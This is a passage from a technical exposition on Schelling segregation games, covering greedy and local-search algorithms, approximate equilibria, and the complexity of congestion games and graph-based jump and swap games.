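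A resource that no remaining red agent can use should count as having a red share of 0, even if it has no blue users yet. The published pseudocode divides the number of red agents by the number of blue agents, which gives 0/0 in that case, and ranking the resource first would produce a wrong result. For example, suppose a red agent can use only resource 2 and a blue agent can use 1 or 2. If the algorithm removed resource 1 first, the blue agent would have to share resource 2 with the red agent, leaving resource 1 empty.

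A longer example, calculated for this report, has τ = 1 and three schools, A, B and C. Among the red families, 30 can use A or B and 20 can use B or C. Among the blue families, 10 can use only B, 20 can use A or C, and 30 can use B or C.

| Round | Red share A can reach | Red share B can reach | Red share C can reach | School removed, with its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30/30 | 50/60 | 20/20 | A, with 30 red |
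| 2 | – | 20/30 | 20/40 | B, with 20 red and 10 blue |
| 3 | – | – | 0/50 | C, with 50 blue |

Welfare is about 96.7, which is the optimum. At τ = 1 a school's welfare is a convex function of its two headcounts, so some optimum keeps each of the five groups of families together, which leaves only 16 cases to check. But A and C tie in the first round. If the algorithm picks C first, C gets 20 red families, A ends up with 30 red and 20 blue, and B with 40 blue. That is also an impact-blind equilibrium, but its welfare is only 86. The algorithm guarantees a stable assignment but not high welfare, so running it once for each way of breaking a tie and keeping the best result is worthwhile.

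The resulting assignment is stable. As the algorithm proceeds, a resource can only lose available red agents and gain blue ones, so the red share it can reach never rises. Resources therefore leave the game in order of their final red share, highest first. A red agent goes to the first of her resources to leave, so none of her other resources has a higher red share. A blue agent goes to the last of hers to leave, so none of her other resources has a higher blue share. Capping the shares at τ does not reverse their order, so the same assignment is an impact-blind equilibrium for every threshold.

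With m access links and k resources, the algorithm runs in O((m + k) log k) time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of (m + k) log k. It handles each link once and keeps the resources in a priority queue, a data structure that quickly returns the item with the highest value. If 10,000 families can each use three of 100 schools, (m + k) log k is about 200,000, and a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. The conference version of the paper states a slightly better bound, O(m + k log k). Its argument relies on queue updates taking almost no time. In the kind of queue it uses, that holds only for updates that move an item towards the front, and here every update moves a resource back.

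### What the result is worth to agents who count themselves

In the six-agent example, the fixed blue agent starts on resource 2. Resource 1 can reach a red share of 1 and resource 2 a share of 3/4, so the algorithm removes resource 1 first, along with its single red user. The free blue agent must then use resource 2. The resulting assignment is the social optimum, but she would move to resource 1 if she accounted for the effect of her own arrival on its red share. Gadea Harder and colleagues use this game to show that the algorithm need not find an impact-aware equilibrium.

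She would gain only a factor of 1.25 here. If resource 2 had ten fixed red users instead of three, the algorithm would make the same choices, and the free agent would be one of two blue agents among twelve users, with a share of 1/6. On resource 1 she could have 1/2, three times as much. With r fixed red users the factor is (r + 2)/4, which grows without limit, so an impact-blind equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from stable for agents who account for their own impact.

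We can show that only blue agents can suffer this. When the algorithm sends a red agent to a resource, it has already compared that resource with the others she could use, counting her among the red agents at each. If she later moved to one of those others, it would have no more red users than the algorithm counted and no fewer blue ones, so her share there could not exceed the one she has.

Swapping the colours therefore protects the blue agents instead. In the six-agent example, the swapped algorithm sends the free blue agent to resource 1, which gives the impact-aware equilibrium. The swap does not work in general, because red agents may then want to move. In a game made up of the six-agent example and a separate copy with the colours exchanged, each version of the algorithm fails in one half.

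The failure also needs a resource where the mover's type is absent or rare. Suppose a red agent has share s in an impact-blind equilibrium and considers a resource with n₂ users, R₂ of them red. If she has not reached the threshold, s is at least R₂/n₂, and after moving she would have

$$\frac{R_2+1}{n_2+1} < \frac{R_2+1}{n_2} = \left(1+\frac1{R_2}\right)\frac{R_2}{n_2} \le \left(1+\frac1{R_2}\right)s.$$

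A user therefore gains less than 5 per cent by moving to a resource that already has at least twenty users of her own type. If every school has at least twenty pupils of each colour, the greedy result is a 1.05-approximate equilibrium for impact-aware families, so there is little reason to search for a closer approximation.

*Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) takes a similar view of congestion games in which travellers gain by sharing a route. It notes that one traveller's effect is usually small in practice. If travellers ignore their own effect, their best responses converge even when everyone moves at once, whereas travellers who count it can cycle. Ignoring one's own arrival also stops the cycle in the earlier example of two red agents who swap places forever, because each agent then sees a share of one half at both resources and stays where she is.

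### Local search on welfare

When some resources have few or no users of one colour, the greedy result needs repair. Gadea Harder and colleagues repair it one move at a time, each move raising welfare calculated as if τ were 1.

1. Start from any assignment, for instance the greedy one.
2. For each agent and each other resource she can use, calculate how much her move would change welfare, using the formula for ΔW from the section on selfish moves.
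3. Make any move that raises welfare, whether or not the mover herself gains.
4. Stop when no single move raises it.

At the end, for any threshold, no agent who counts her own arrival can more than double her utility by moving, so the assignment is a 2-approximate impact-aware equilibrium.

When the search stops, the assignment is an impact-blind equilibrium, because every impact-blind improving move raises welfare at τ = 1. No red agent can then more than double her utility by moving. By the inequality above, her gain is below a factor of 2 at any resource that already has a red user. If moving to an empty resource more than doubled her utility, the move would count as an impact-blind improvement, and the search would already have made it.

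That leaves a resource with b blue users and no red ones. She would have a share of 1/(b + 1) there, and for this to be more than twice s, s must be below 1/(2(b + 1)). If she leaves a resource with n₁ users, B₁ of them blue, the formula gives

$$\frac{\Delta W}{2} = \frac{B_1^2}{n_1(n_1-1)} - \frac{b^2}{b(b+1)} > (1-s)^2 - \frac{b}{b+1} \ge 1-2s-\frac{b}{b+1} > 0.$$

Her move would raise welfare, so the search could not have stopped. (Gadea Harder and colleagues instead add up the changes at the two resources separately. One equals sign in their derivation should be "at least", but their conclusion still holds.) Lowering the threshold τ never increases the factor by which a move improves an agent's utility, so the guarantee holds for every τ.

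The search has to use welfare at τ = 1 even when the actual threshold is lower. In the eight-agent example with τ = 3/5, a blue agent wants to leave the social optimum even if she ignores her own arrival. A search on actual welfare would stop at that optimum, and the first step of the proof would fail.

In the enlarged example with ten red users, the search starts from the greedy result, which has a welfare of 9.67. Moving the free agent to resource 1 lowers the red agent's utility there by 1/2 and gives the free agent 1/2, so resource 1 still contributes 1 to welfare. Resource 2's contribution rises from 104/12 to 101/11, which brings total welfare to 10.18. No other agent has a choice, so the search ends with the free agent's utility at 1/2. With only three red users, as in the original game, the same move would lower welfare, so the search would not make it. In this family of games, the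 search moves the free agent whenever resource 2 has at least four fixed red users.

This method cannot guarantee a factor better than 2. Suppose resource 1 has ten fixed red users, and resource 2 has 952 red and 48 blue users, of whom only one, a blue agent, can move. Blue agents make up 4.8 per cent of the users on resource 2, and if she moved to resource 1 she would make up 1/11 of its users, or 9.1 per cent, which is 1.89 times as much. The search does not make this move because it would lower welfare by about 0.004. In larger games of this kind, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to 2.

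Gadea Harder and colleagues bound the running time by O(n⁵m) for n agents. ΔW is twice the difference between two fractions whose denominators multiply to at most n⁴/16, so a positive ΔW is at least 32/n⁴. Welfare at τ = 1 lies between n/2 and n, so there are at most n⁵/64 moves, and each requires one pass over the m links. For 100 agents, the bound is about 156 million moves. For the 10,000 families in the earlier example, the bound is too large to be useful in practice, though an actual run may be far shorter.

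The search can make moves that hurt the agent who moves, so it is a tool for a planner and does not describe how selfish agents would behave. If it starts from the impact-aware equilibrium of the six-agent example, it moves the free agent back to resource 2, where she is worse off.

### Improving moves up to a chosen tolerance

A guaranteed factor of 2 was valuable as long as exact impact-aware equilibria might not exist for thresholds above one half. Alimi and colleagues have since shown that the most obvious method, letting agents improve one at a time until nobody has much left to gain, does better.

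1. Choose a tolerance β of at least 1, and start from any assignment.
2. Look for an agent who could multiply her utility by more than β by moving, counting her own arrival.
3. Move her, and update the headcounts at the two resources involved.
4. Stop when no such agent remains.

The result is a β-approximate equilibrium by construction, and an exact one when β = 1. The procedure stops because each move divides the binomial potential P by the factor by which the mover's share increases. Alimi and colleagues use the logarithm of P to bound the number of moves. In a game with n agents, two different shares differ by a factor of at least 1 + 1/n², so each move lowers the logarithm by at least about 1/n², and the logarithm is at most a constant multiple of n. With two types, finding an exact equilibrium therefore takes at most O(n³) moves, and O(n⁴k) time with k resources. A larger β reduces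 the number of moves.

Computing an exact equilibrium thus has a better time bound than finding an approximate one by welfare search. At τ = 1, the welfare search remains useful when a planner wants to improve a given assignment without lowering its welfare, since selfish moves can lower it. The greedy algorithm is still by far the fastest, and its result is a natural starting point. In the enlarged example, only the free agent wants to move, so for any β below 3 one move completes the repair.

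With more than two types, only this last procedure keeps its guarantee. The greedy algorithm relies on the order of resources by red share being the reverse of their order by blue share, and with a third colour no single order works for all types. The proof for the welfare search fails because impact-blind moves can then lower welfare. P has a version for any number of types, and the bound on the number of moves grows only logarithmically in the number of types.

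Approximate equilibria are much harder to compute in ordinary congestion games. In *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2011) report that finding even an approximate equilibrium is in general PLS-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem of searching for a local optimum by small improvements, and no fast method is known for such problems. Earlier researchers had also constructed congestion games in which every sequence of approximate improving moves from some starting point is exponentially long. The difficulty is that Rosenthal's potential tracks absolute gains, so a player with tiny costs can halve them repeatedly while the potential hardly changes. In the Schelling Resource Selection Game, by contrast, the logarithm of P tracks relative gains, and every share lies between 1/n and 1.

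For congestion games with linear costs, Caragiannis and colleagues get around the obstacle by controlling the order of moves. They sort players into blocks by the lowest cost each could have playing alone, and start with the highest-cost block. In each phase, players in the current block move only if they can cut their costs by a factor slightly above 2, while players in the next block move for almost any gain. Players don't move again after their block's phase. This method finds an equilibrium up to a factor of 2 + ε in polynomial time, for any small positive ε. The Schelling game doesn't require this control, since any order of moves works.

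### Checking the result

One can check an assignment without knowing how anybody found it.

1. Go through the agents once and count the red and blue users of each resource.
2. Go through the access links that are not in use. For a link between a red agent and a resource with R₂ red users among n₂, her share after moving would be (R₂ + 1)/(n₂ + 1). Cap it at τ and divide it by her present utility. For a blue agent, use the blue count.
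3. Keep the largest of these ratios.

If the largest ratio is at most 1, the assignment is an impact-aware equilibrium. Otherwise, this ratio is the smallest β for which the assignment is a β-approximate equilibrium. The test for an impact-blind equilibrium omits the two added 1s and treats an empty resource as having a share of 1. The check takes time proportional to m + k. Comparing fractions by cross-multiplying requires only whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors when two shares are nearly equal.

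In the six-agent example, the optimum has one unused link, from the free agent to resource 1, with a ratio of (1/2)/(2/5) = 1.25. The previous section's equilibrium, which has a welfare of 54 against an optimum of 104, has 104 unused links with a largest ratio of 2/3, so it passes the check. Stability is easy to verify this way, but no fast way to verify optimality is known.

### When a near-equilibrium is better than an exact one

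Even when an exact equilibrium (β = 1) is feasible to compute, a larger β can give higher welfare. In the six-agent example, a tolerance of 1.25 keeps the optimum's welfare of 3.6, while the exact equilibrium has welfare 3.5. Caragiannis and colleagues also remark that approximate equilibria may be more useful in practice, since they allow for small errors in how a model describes people's preferences.

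Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, worked out this trade-off for congestion games with linear costs. A looser tolerance admits more assignments, which worsens the worst equilibrium and improves the best. If players accept costs 10 per cent above the best they could get by moving, the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to about 2.89, while the upper bound on the price of stability falls from about 1.58 to 1.49. That bound reaches 1 when players accept costs up to twice the best they could get by moving, because the optimum is then itself an approximate equilibrium.

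In the Schelling Resource Selection Game at τ = 1, the social optimum is also always a 2-approximate impact-aware equilibrium. No single move can raise welfare at the optimum, so by the proof for the welfare search, no agent there can more than double her utility by moving. If a planner can find the optimum, and agents are willing to stay unless moving would more than double their utility, no welfare is lost to selfishness.

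Loosening the tolerance has a milder effect on welfare here than in congestion games. It can't raise the price of anarchy, which already covers every assignment, but it can still lead to lower welfare in a particular game. In the four-agent example from the second section, each agent could multiply her utility by 4/3 by moving. With τ = 1 and a tolerance of 4/3 or more, the procedure would accept this assignment, which has a welfare of 2, while every exact equilibrium has a welfare of 4.

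## What greater accuracy costs in computing time

A planner who lets agents improve one at a time must decide how large a gain justifies a move. A larger tolerance β ends the process sooner. We can use the binomial potential P, which falls with every improving move, to work out how much sooner.

### Counting the moves

These bounds are calculations made here. Each permitted move divides P, which lies between 1 and 2ⁿ for n agents, by more than β. After T moves, β^T must therefore be less than 2ⁿ, which gives

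$$T < \frac{n}{\log_2 \beta}.$$

When β is close to 1, this is about 0.69n/(β − 1), so ten times the accuracy costs about ten times as many moves.

At β = 1 the formula gives no limit, but a move cannot gain an arbitrarily small amount. Suppose a red agent leaves a resource with R₁ red agents among its n₁ users for one with R₂ among n₂. Her share grows by the factor

$$\frac{(R_2+1)\,n_1}{R_1\,(n_2+1)}.$$

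An improving move multiplies the mover's share by a ratio of whole numbers with denominator R₁(n₂ + 1). The numerator is larger, so the ratio is at least 1 + 1/(R₁(n₂ + 1)). The resource she leaves must have at least one blue user, or she would have no reason to move, so R₁ is at most n₁ − 1. R₁ and n₂ + 1 then add up to at most n, so their product is at most n²/4. Every improving move therefore multiplies the mover's share by at least 1 + 4/n². Substituting this for β gives a limit of about 0.17n³ moves to reach an exact equilibrium, which supplies the constant in the O(n³) bound of Alimi and colleagues.

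The table applies these limits to 1,000 agents who can each use three resources. It assumes that a computer checks all 3,000 access links before each move, at a billion checks per second.

| Target | Most moves possible | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1,000 | 0.003 seconds |
| β = 1.1 | 7,300 | 0.02 seconds |
| β = 1.01 | 69,700 | 0.2 seconds |
| β = 1.001 | 693,500 | 2 seconds |
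| exact equilibrium | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 9 minutes |
| β = 2, by welfare search | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.5 years |

The last row uses the previous section's limit of n⁵/64 moves for the welfare search of Gadea Harder and colleagues. That limit is about 90,000 times the limit for an exact equilibrium.

All these figures are upper bounds, and typical runs may be far shorter. Suppose 500 red and 500 blue agents share one resource, a second is empty, every agent can use both, and τ = 1. If the red agents move to the empty resource one after another, the colours are separated after 500 moves. The same 500 moves occur for every β below 2, including β = 1, where the bound is 1.7 × 10⁸.

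The cubic bound is also higher than necessary with only two resources. P depends only on the headcounts and falls with every move, so no combination of headcounts can recur. With 500 agents of each colour there are 501 × 501 = 251,001 combinations, so a run can have at most 251,000 moves.

An uneven population also lowers the bounds. P can't exceed the number of ways to choose the red agents from all n, because choosing them resource by resource is one way to do so. With 900 red and 100 blue agents, this number is about 2⁴⁶⁴ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so every bound in the table that comes from P falls by more than half.

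### Why congestion games in general are harder

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding an exact pure equilibrium of an ordinary congestion game is PLS-complete. PLS ("polynomial local search") is the class of problems from the previous section in which the goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve.

Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, illustrate the source of the difficulty with the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two sides so that moving any single node would not increase the number of links between the sides. This is easy, because each improvement adds at least one link and the total cannot exceed the number of links in the network. If the links have weights and the total weight replaces the number of links, the problem becomes PLS-complete, because the total can rise in steps that are tiny compared with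 its range. The Schelling Resource Selection Game is like the unweighted version, because agents' shares depend only on headcounts.

Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that finding a β-approximate equilibrium is also PLS-complete for every β above 1 that is computable in polynomial time.

Scheder and Tantow have a short proof of the hardness result. They start from a logical formula whose clauses have a strict order of priority, and look for truth values that cannot be improved by changing one variable. Each variable becomes a player who chooses "true" or "false", and each clause becomes a resource. A player uses every clause that contains her variable and that her choice does not satisfy. A clause is false exactly when all the players whose variables are in it use it, and it then has a cost of (1 + β)^j for each of them, where j is its priority,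 counted from 0. Otherwise its cost is zero.

For example, let β = 2 and take three clauses:

- X or Y, which costs 9 when false
- not-X or Y, which costs 3 when false
- not-X or not-Y, which costs 1 when false

Both players start at "false", so the clause "X or Y" is false and each has a cost of 9. X switches to "true", which makes "not-X or Y" false and lowers both costs to 3. Y then switches to "true", which leaves Y with a cost of 1 from the last clause. X switches back to "false", and both costs are then 0. Each move cuts the mover's cost by more than half, so a tolerance of 2 does not stop play any earlier than a tolerance of 1 would.

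In general, a move that repairs the clause with priority j saves at least (1 + β)^j, while all clauses of lower priority together cost less than (1 + β)^j/β. Every improving move therefore cuts the mover's cost by more than a factor of β, so the approximate equilibria are the same as the exact ones. The small example ends after three moves, but larger ones can take exponentially many. Finding an equilibrium remains PLS-complete even when each player has only two strategies and no resource has more than four users.

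The construction needs costs that span a very wide range, but in the Schelling game, one of 1,000 agents can double her utility at most nine times before others' moves reduce it.

Letting players randomise does not make the exact problem easy either. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) study players who choose routes through a network in which the delay on each link is proportional to its number of users. They prove that finding an equilibrium is complete for CLS when players may mix routes at random. CLS is the class of problems that belong to both PLS and PPAD, and PPAD captures the problem of finding Nash equilibria in games generally. Completeness for CLS is strong evidence that no fast method exists.

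Congestion games in which each player uses a single resource are an easy exception. Each of the k resources has at most n possible costs, so all the costs can be sorted into one list and each replaced by its rank. Players still prefer the same moves, because each compares only one cost with another. Rosenthal's potential is then a sum of n whole numbers, each at most nk, so it can fall at most n²k times. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) uses the same count for a wider class of games. The argument fails when players add up the costs of several resources, because replacing costs with ranks can change which sum is larger.

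### When a near-equilibrium is quick to find

Players in some congestion games reach a near-equilibrium quickly. Chien and Sinclair's *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* shows this under two conditions. The game must be symmetric, meaning that all players have the same available strategies, and adding one user must never multiply a resource's cost by more than a factor α. Players move only if they can cut their costs by more than a fraction ε, and the player with the largest relative gain moves first. Play then ends within about (nα/ε) log(nC) moves, where n is the number of players and C is the highest cost any player can face. With 1,000 players, α = 2, ε = 1 per cent and costs of up to a million, the bound is about 4.1 million moves.

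The proof relies on Rosenthal's potential never exceeding the sum of all players' costs, so the highest player cost is at least 1/n of the potential. If another player moves, the highest-cost player could have switched to the mover's new strategy at no more than α times the mover's new cost. Her relative gain from doing so would have been no larger than the mover's, so the mover's old cost was at least 1/α of hers. Each move therefore lowers the potential by at least a fraction ε/(αn) of its current value.

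Symmetry and the limit on jumps in cost both matter. Any congestion game can be made symmetric by giving each player a private resource that has a low cost for one user and a very high cost for two, but the limit on jumps rules this out. Skopalik and Vöcking showed that limited jumps are not enough without symmetry. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) shows that the problem is PLS-complete even under both conditions if costs can be negative. The Schelling game needs neither condition. Limits on access make it asymmetric, but the bound from P holds for any pattern of access and any order of moves.

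Chien and Sinclair also let players differ in tolerance, and found that impatient players cannot force patient ones to move often. A calculation made here gives the same result for the Schelling game. Suppose patient families move only for a gain of more than 10 per cent, while impatient ones move for any gain. Every move lowers P, and each move by a patient family divides it by more than 1.1. Among 1,000 families, the patient ones therefore make at most 7,300 moves in total, however often the others move.

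The method of Caragiannis and colleagues works without symmetry and reaches a factor slightly above 2 for linear costs. However, its bound on the number of moves grows faster than n⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 players. The method also requires linear costs to have no negative terms. With negative constants, finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for any factor, even if every cost that a player actually faces is positive.

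*Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, 2020) lowered the factor from 2 to 1.61 by having players respond to adjusted costs while the algorithm runs. It also reduced the factor from 6 to 3.35 for polynomial costs of degree 2, and from 571 to 98 for degree 5. These appear to be the best published factors as of late 2026. Caragiannis and colleagues suspected that no fast method gets arbitrarily close to 1 for linear costs, and that question seems to remain open. Scheder and Tantow's hardness proof covers polynomial costs only if their degree grows with the size of the game.

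The hard cases may also be rare. Giannakopoulos (2023), in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, adds independent random noise to the cost of every resource at every level of use. The expected number of moves to a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium is then polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, whatever the starting point and the order of moves. The size of the bound depends on how concentrated the noise is. Constructions like the clause game need costs tuned more finely than real travel times or prices are likely to be.

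### Accuracy does not buy welfare

A smaller β makes an assignment more stable, not better, and the price of anarchy is the same for every β.

In individual games, even a tiny tolerance can greatly raise or lower the welfare of the equilibria. In the larger version of the six-agent example, with 50 free blue agents and 50 small resources, suppose all the free agents are on the main resource. Each would gain only half a per cent in utility by leaving, so this assignment is an approximate equilibrium at a tolerance of half a per cent. Its welfare is 12 per cent higher than that of the only exact equilibrium.

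However, the tolerance does not lead agents to the better assignment. If the free agents start on their small resources, they stay there, because moving to the main resource would reduce their utility from 1/2 to about 1/3.

The four-agent example shows the opposite effect if each of its two resources has 50 red and 50 blue users instead of one of each. A red agent who moves raises her share from 1/2 to 51/101, a factor of 1.0099. With β = 1.01 nobody moves and welfare is 100, while every exact equilibrium has welfare 200. But if one red agent moves anyway, the next can gain 3 per cent by following her, and the moves continue until the colours are separated.

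In traffic, too, near-equilibria can be better or worse than exact ones. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) describes a trip with ten stages, each offering two roads. One road always takes 1 hour, and the other takes a number of hours equal to the fraction of drivers who use it. (The hours are added here.) In equilibrium everyone uses the variable road at every stage, and the trip takes 10 hours.

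Suppose instead that a different tenth of the drivers takes the constant road at each stage. The variable roads then take 0.9 hours each, and everyone's trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. The fastest route takes 9 hours, so each driver tolerates a route about 1 per cent slower than the best and saves 9 per cent of the equilibrium travel time. Cheng and Jiang proved that, for a small tolerance ε and when each road's travel time is linear in its traffic, total travel time can be above or below the equilibrium's by a fraction of up to about √ε. A tolerance of 1 per cent can therefore change it by roughly 10 per cent.

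*Fast convergence to nearly optimal solutions in potential games* (2008) shows that players in congestion games can quickly reach states with a total cost close to the optimum, even where reaching an approximate equilibrium may take exponentially many moves.

It can also be easy to compute an equilibrium but hard to find a good one. *Fair Coordination in Strategic Scheduling* (Lee, Bullinger and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which jobs of different lengths each choose one of several identical machines and benefit from a lighter load. Assigning the longest jobs first, each to the machine with the least work so far, gives an exact equilibrium in O(n log n) time. But deciding whether some equilibrium keeps every machine's load below a given limit is NP-complete.

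The Schelling Resource Selection Game has the same gap, since finding its best equilibrium is NP-hard. A planner with spare computing time can run the procedure from many starting assignments and at several tolerances, then keep the highest-welfare result that is stable enough. With 1,000 agents and β = 1.01, a hundred runs take at most about 20 seconds.

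## When each place holds only one agent: Schelling games on graphs

In Schelling's board model, each place holds one person and neighbourhoods overlap. Game theorists now study this structure as *Schelling games on graphs*, which lack several of the guarantees that hold for shared resources.

### Jumping and swapping

The places are the nodes of a graph, and two nodes are neighbours if a link joins them. Each node holds at most one agent. An agent's utility is the own-type share among her neighbours, not counting herself, or 0 if she has no neighbours. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues study, agents have no threshold, so they always want a higher share. Some agents may be *stubborn*, meaning they never leave their node, such as older residents or owners who owe more than their house is worth.

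In a *jump game* there are more nodes than agents, and an agent can move to any empty node. In a *swap game* every node has an occupant, and two agents trade places if both gain. An assignment is an equilibrium of a jump game if no agent wants to jump, and of a swap game if no two agents both want to swap. Two agents of the same colour never swap, because they cannot both gain.

Jump games suit cities with vacant homes, while swap games suit tight housing markets. Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2020) note in *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* that in many cities less than 1 per cent of the housing is vacant. Both kinds of game describe houses or office desks better than schools and clubs, where everybody mixes with everybody. A large apartment building can be modelled as one shared resource if residents care about the whole building, or as a graph if they care about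 who lives next door.

### Games without an equilibrium

Improving moves always end at an equilibrium in the Schelling Resource Selection Game, but on a graph an equilibrium may not exist. Agarwal and colleagues give an example, a swap game with five red and five blue agents on a tree. The top node has three middle nodes below it, each with two leaves.

At least two of the middle nodes must have occupants of the same colour. Say that M1 and M2 are both red.

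- If M1 and M2 each have a blue leaf, the red agent at M1 trades places with the blue agent below M2. The red agent's only neighbour is then red, and the blue agent, who had no blue neighbour, gets one.
- If not, one of them, say M1, has two red leaves. Four of the five red agents are now accounted for, so M2 has at least one blue leaf. If the top agent is blue, the red agent at M1 trades places with that leaf, which raises her share from 2/3 to 1 and the blue agent's from 0 to 1/3.
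- If the top agent is red instead, she trades places with the blue leaf below M2, and the gains are the same.

In every possible assignment, therefore, some pair of agents wants to swap. A jump game on a similar tree with eleven nodes and ten agents also has no equilibrium.

Stubborn neighbours can produce the same effect with only two mobile agents. Suppose both are red and can choose among three homes. Home x has one red and two blue stubborn neighbours, home y has 41 red and 80 blue, and home z has 5 red and 7 blue. Homes x and y are also next to each other. If the mobile agents live at x and y, the share of red neighbours at y is 42/122, or 34 per cent, so the agent there moves to z, where her share is 5/12, or 42 per cent. This leaves the agent at x with a share of 1/3, so she moves to y, where she gets 41/121. The agent at z then moves to x, where her share is 1/2 because she has a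 red neighbour at y. The two agents are now back at x and y. The move from x to y raises the agent's share by less than 2 per cent of its value, so agents who ignored gains that small would stay at x and z.

Agarwal and colleagues use these three homes to prove that deciding whether a jump game has an equilibrium is NP-complete. They start from the problem of finding a *clique* of a given size in a network, which is a set of nodes that are all linked to each other. For a clique of five, they take five mobile red agents and add two areas to the three homes. One has three free homes, each with 11 red neighbours out of 20. The other is a copy of the network where every home has three stubborn blue neighbours.

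If the network contains a clique of five, the red agents can settle on it. Each then has four red neighbours out of seven, which is more than 11/20, so nobody wants to leave. If there is no such clique, at least one agent in the copy has at most three red neighbours, a share of at most 1/2, and she moves to one of the three homes that offer 11/20 if any is free. Once those homes are full, the remaining two agents are better off at x, y and z than in the copy, and they chase each other there forever. The game has an equilibrium exactly when the network has the clique, and the construction also works for larger cliques.

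This proof requires stubborn agents. Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Equilibria in Schelling Games* that the problem remains NP-hard without them, for both jumps and swaps.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists on stars, paths and rings, and that for a fixed number of types, an algorithm can quickly determine whether a given tree has one. Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2021), in *Not all Strangers are the Same*, proved that jump games on a rectangular grid always have an equilibrium if there are two types of equal size. An equilibrium results from filling the grid column by column, first with all the red agents, then the empty nodes, then the blue agents.

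An equilibrium on a graph can also be fragile. Kreisel and colleagues asked how many links or nodes must be deleted from the graph of a swap game before some pair of agents wants to swap. Such deletions might represent residents leaving a city. On a grid, deleting a single link can break some equilibria, and deleting two well-chosen links can break any of them. On a path, some equilibria can also be broken by deleting one link, while others survive no matter which links are deleted.

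### How good an assignment can be

Finding the social optimum is hard here as well. Suppose every node has an occupant and exactly δ neighbours. (Such a graph is called *regular*.) Each link between a red and a blue agent then costs both of them 1/δ, so with M such links among n agents, welfare is

$$W = n - \frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

The optimum therefore has as few red-blue links as possible. With a fixed number of red agents, this means placing them so that they have as many links as possible among themselves, ideally as a clique. *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (Bullinger, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2020) uses this to prove that maximising welfare is NP-hard even on regular graphs without empty nodes or stubborn agents.

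Deligkas, Eiben and Goldsmith (2022), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation*, showed that the problem is NP-hard even with only one blue agent. They also found a method that works on large graphs when there are few agents of either type and no node has many neighbours. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) shows that maximising welfare is also NP-complete when agents do not care who their neighbours are, so the difficulty does not depend on types.

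However, half of the optimum is always within reach. Bullinger and colleagues place the agents at random. Each neighbour of a red agent is then red with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1), where r is the number of red agents, and the shape of the graph makes no difference. With b blue agents, expected welfare is

$$\frac{r(r-1)+b(b-1)}{n-1},$$

which is at least n/2 − 1. For 50 red and 50 blue agents it is about 49.5. Some assignment must be at least as good as the average, and since welfare cannot exceed n, that assignment has roughly half of the optimal welfare or more.

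Bullinger and colleagues construct an assignment deterministically by filling the nodes one at a time. At each node, they compare the expected welfare of placing a red agent or a blue agent there, assuming that all later agents land at random, and choose the better colour. The expected welfare never falls as the nodes are filled, so the finished assignment is at least as good as the random average. No method can guarantee more for every graph, because if all nodes are linked to each other and the groups are equal in size, every assignment has exactly the average welfare.

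When agents share resources and τ = 1, every assignment has a welfare of at least n/2. On a graph, a random assignment achieves only roughly n/2, and a bad assignment can fall far below that, even if it is an equilibrium.

### One agent at the centre of a star

Suppose 98 red and 2 blue agents occupy a star, a graph in which one central node is linked to 99 leaves, and a blue agent has the centre. The other blue agent, on a leaf, has a share of 1. The blue agent at the centre has a share of 1/99, because one of its 99 neighbours is blue. All 98 red agents have a share of 0, because their only neighbour is blue. Welfare is 1 + 1/99, or about 1.01.

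Any red agent would gain by swapping with the blue agent at the centre. But the blue agent would then have a red agent as her only neighbour, and her share would fall from 1/99 to 0, so she refuses. The assignment is therefore an equilibrium. If a red agent were at the centre instead, she would have a share of 97/99, the 97 red agents on the leaves would each have a share of 1, and the two blue agents would have 0. Welfare would be about 97.98, which is 97 times the welfare at the equilibrium. For n agents, two of them blue, the ratio is n − 3.

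The same happens if agents can jump and there is an extra, empty leaf. A red agent gains nothing by jumping to it, and the blue agent would have no neighbours if she jumped there from the centre.

The bad equilibrium is even Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Bullinger and colleagues use this star to show that a Pareto optimal assignment can fall short of the optimum by a factor of n − 3.

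Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy is unbounded if a type has only one member. A lone blue agent at the centre of a star has no friends, so her utility is 0 at every node and she never gains by moving. While she stays at the centre, everyone else has utility 0 too. The price of anarchy is also unbounded if the graph is disconnected. Suppose that two nodes are linked, all the others are isolated, and each type has two members. If a red and a blue agent occupy the linked pair, everyone has utility 0, and nobody can improve by moving alone or by swapping. Two red agents on the pair would each have utility 1.

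Splitting welfare up by links (a calculation made here) shows why this cannot happen on a shared resource. A link between two agents of the same colour adds 1/d to welfare at each end, where d is the number of neighbours the agent at that end has. On the star, each such link adds 1/99 for the agent at the centre and 1 for the agent on the leaf. All 99 links go through the centre, so the centre agent's colour determines whether 97 links count or only one. No user of a shared resource has such a position. If the 100 agents all used one school, the two blue agents would lower each red agent's share of same-colour users to 98/100, and for agents in the majority this share is always at least half.

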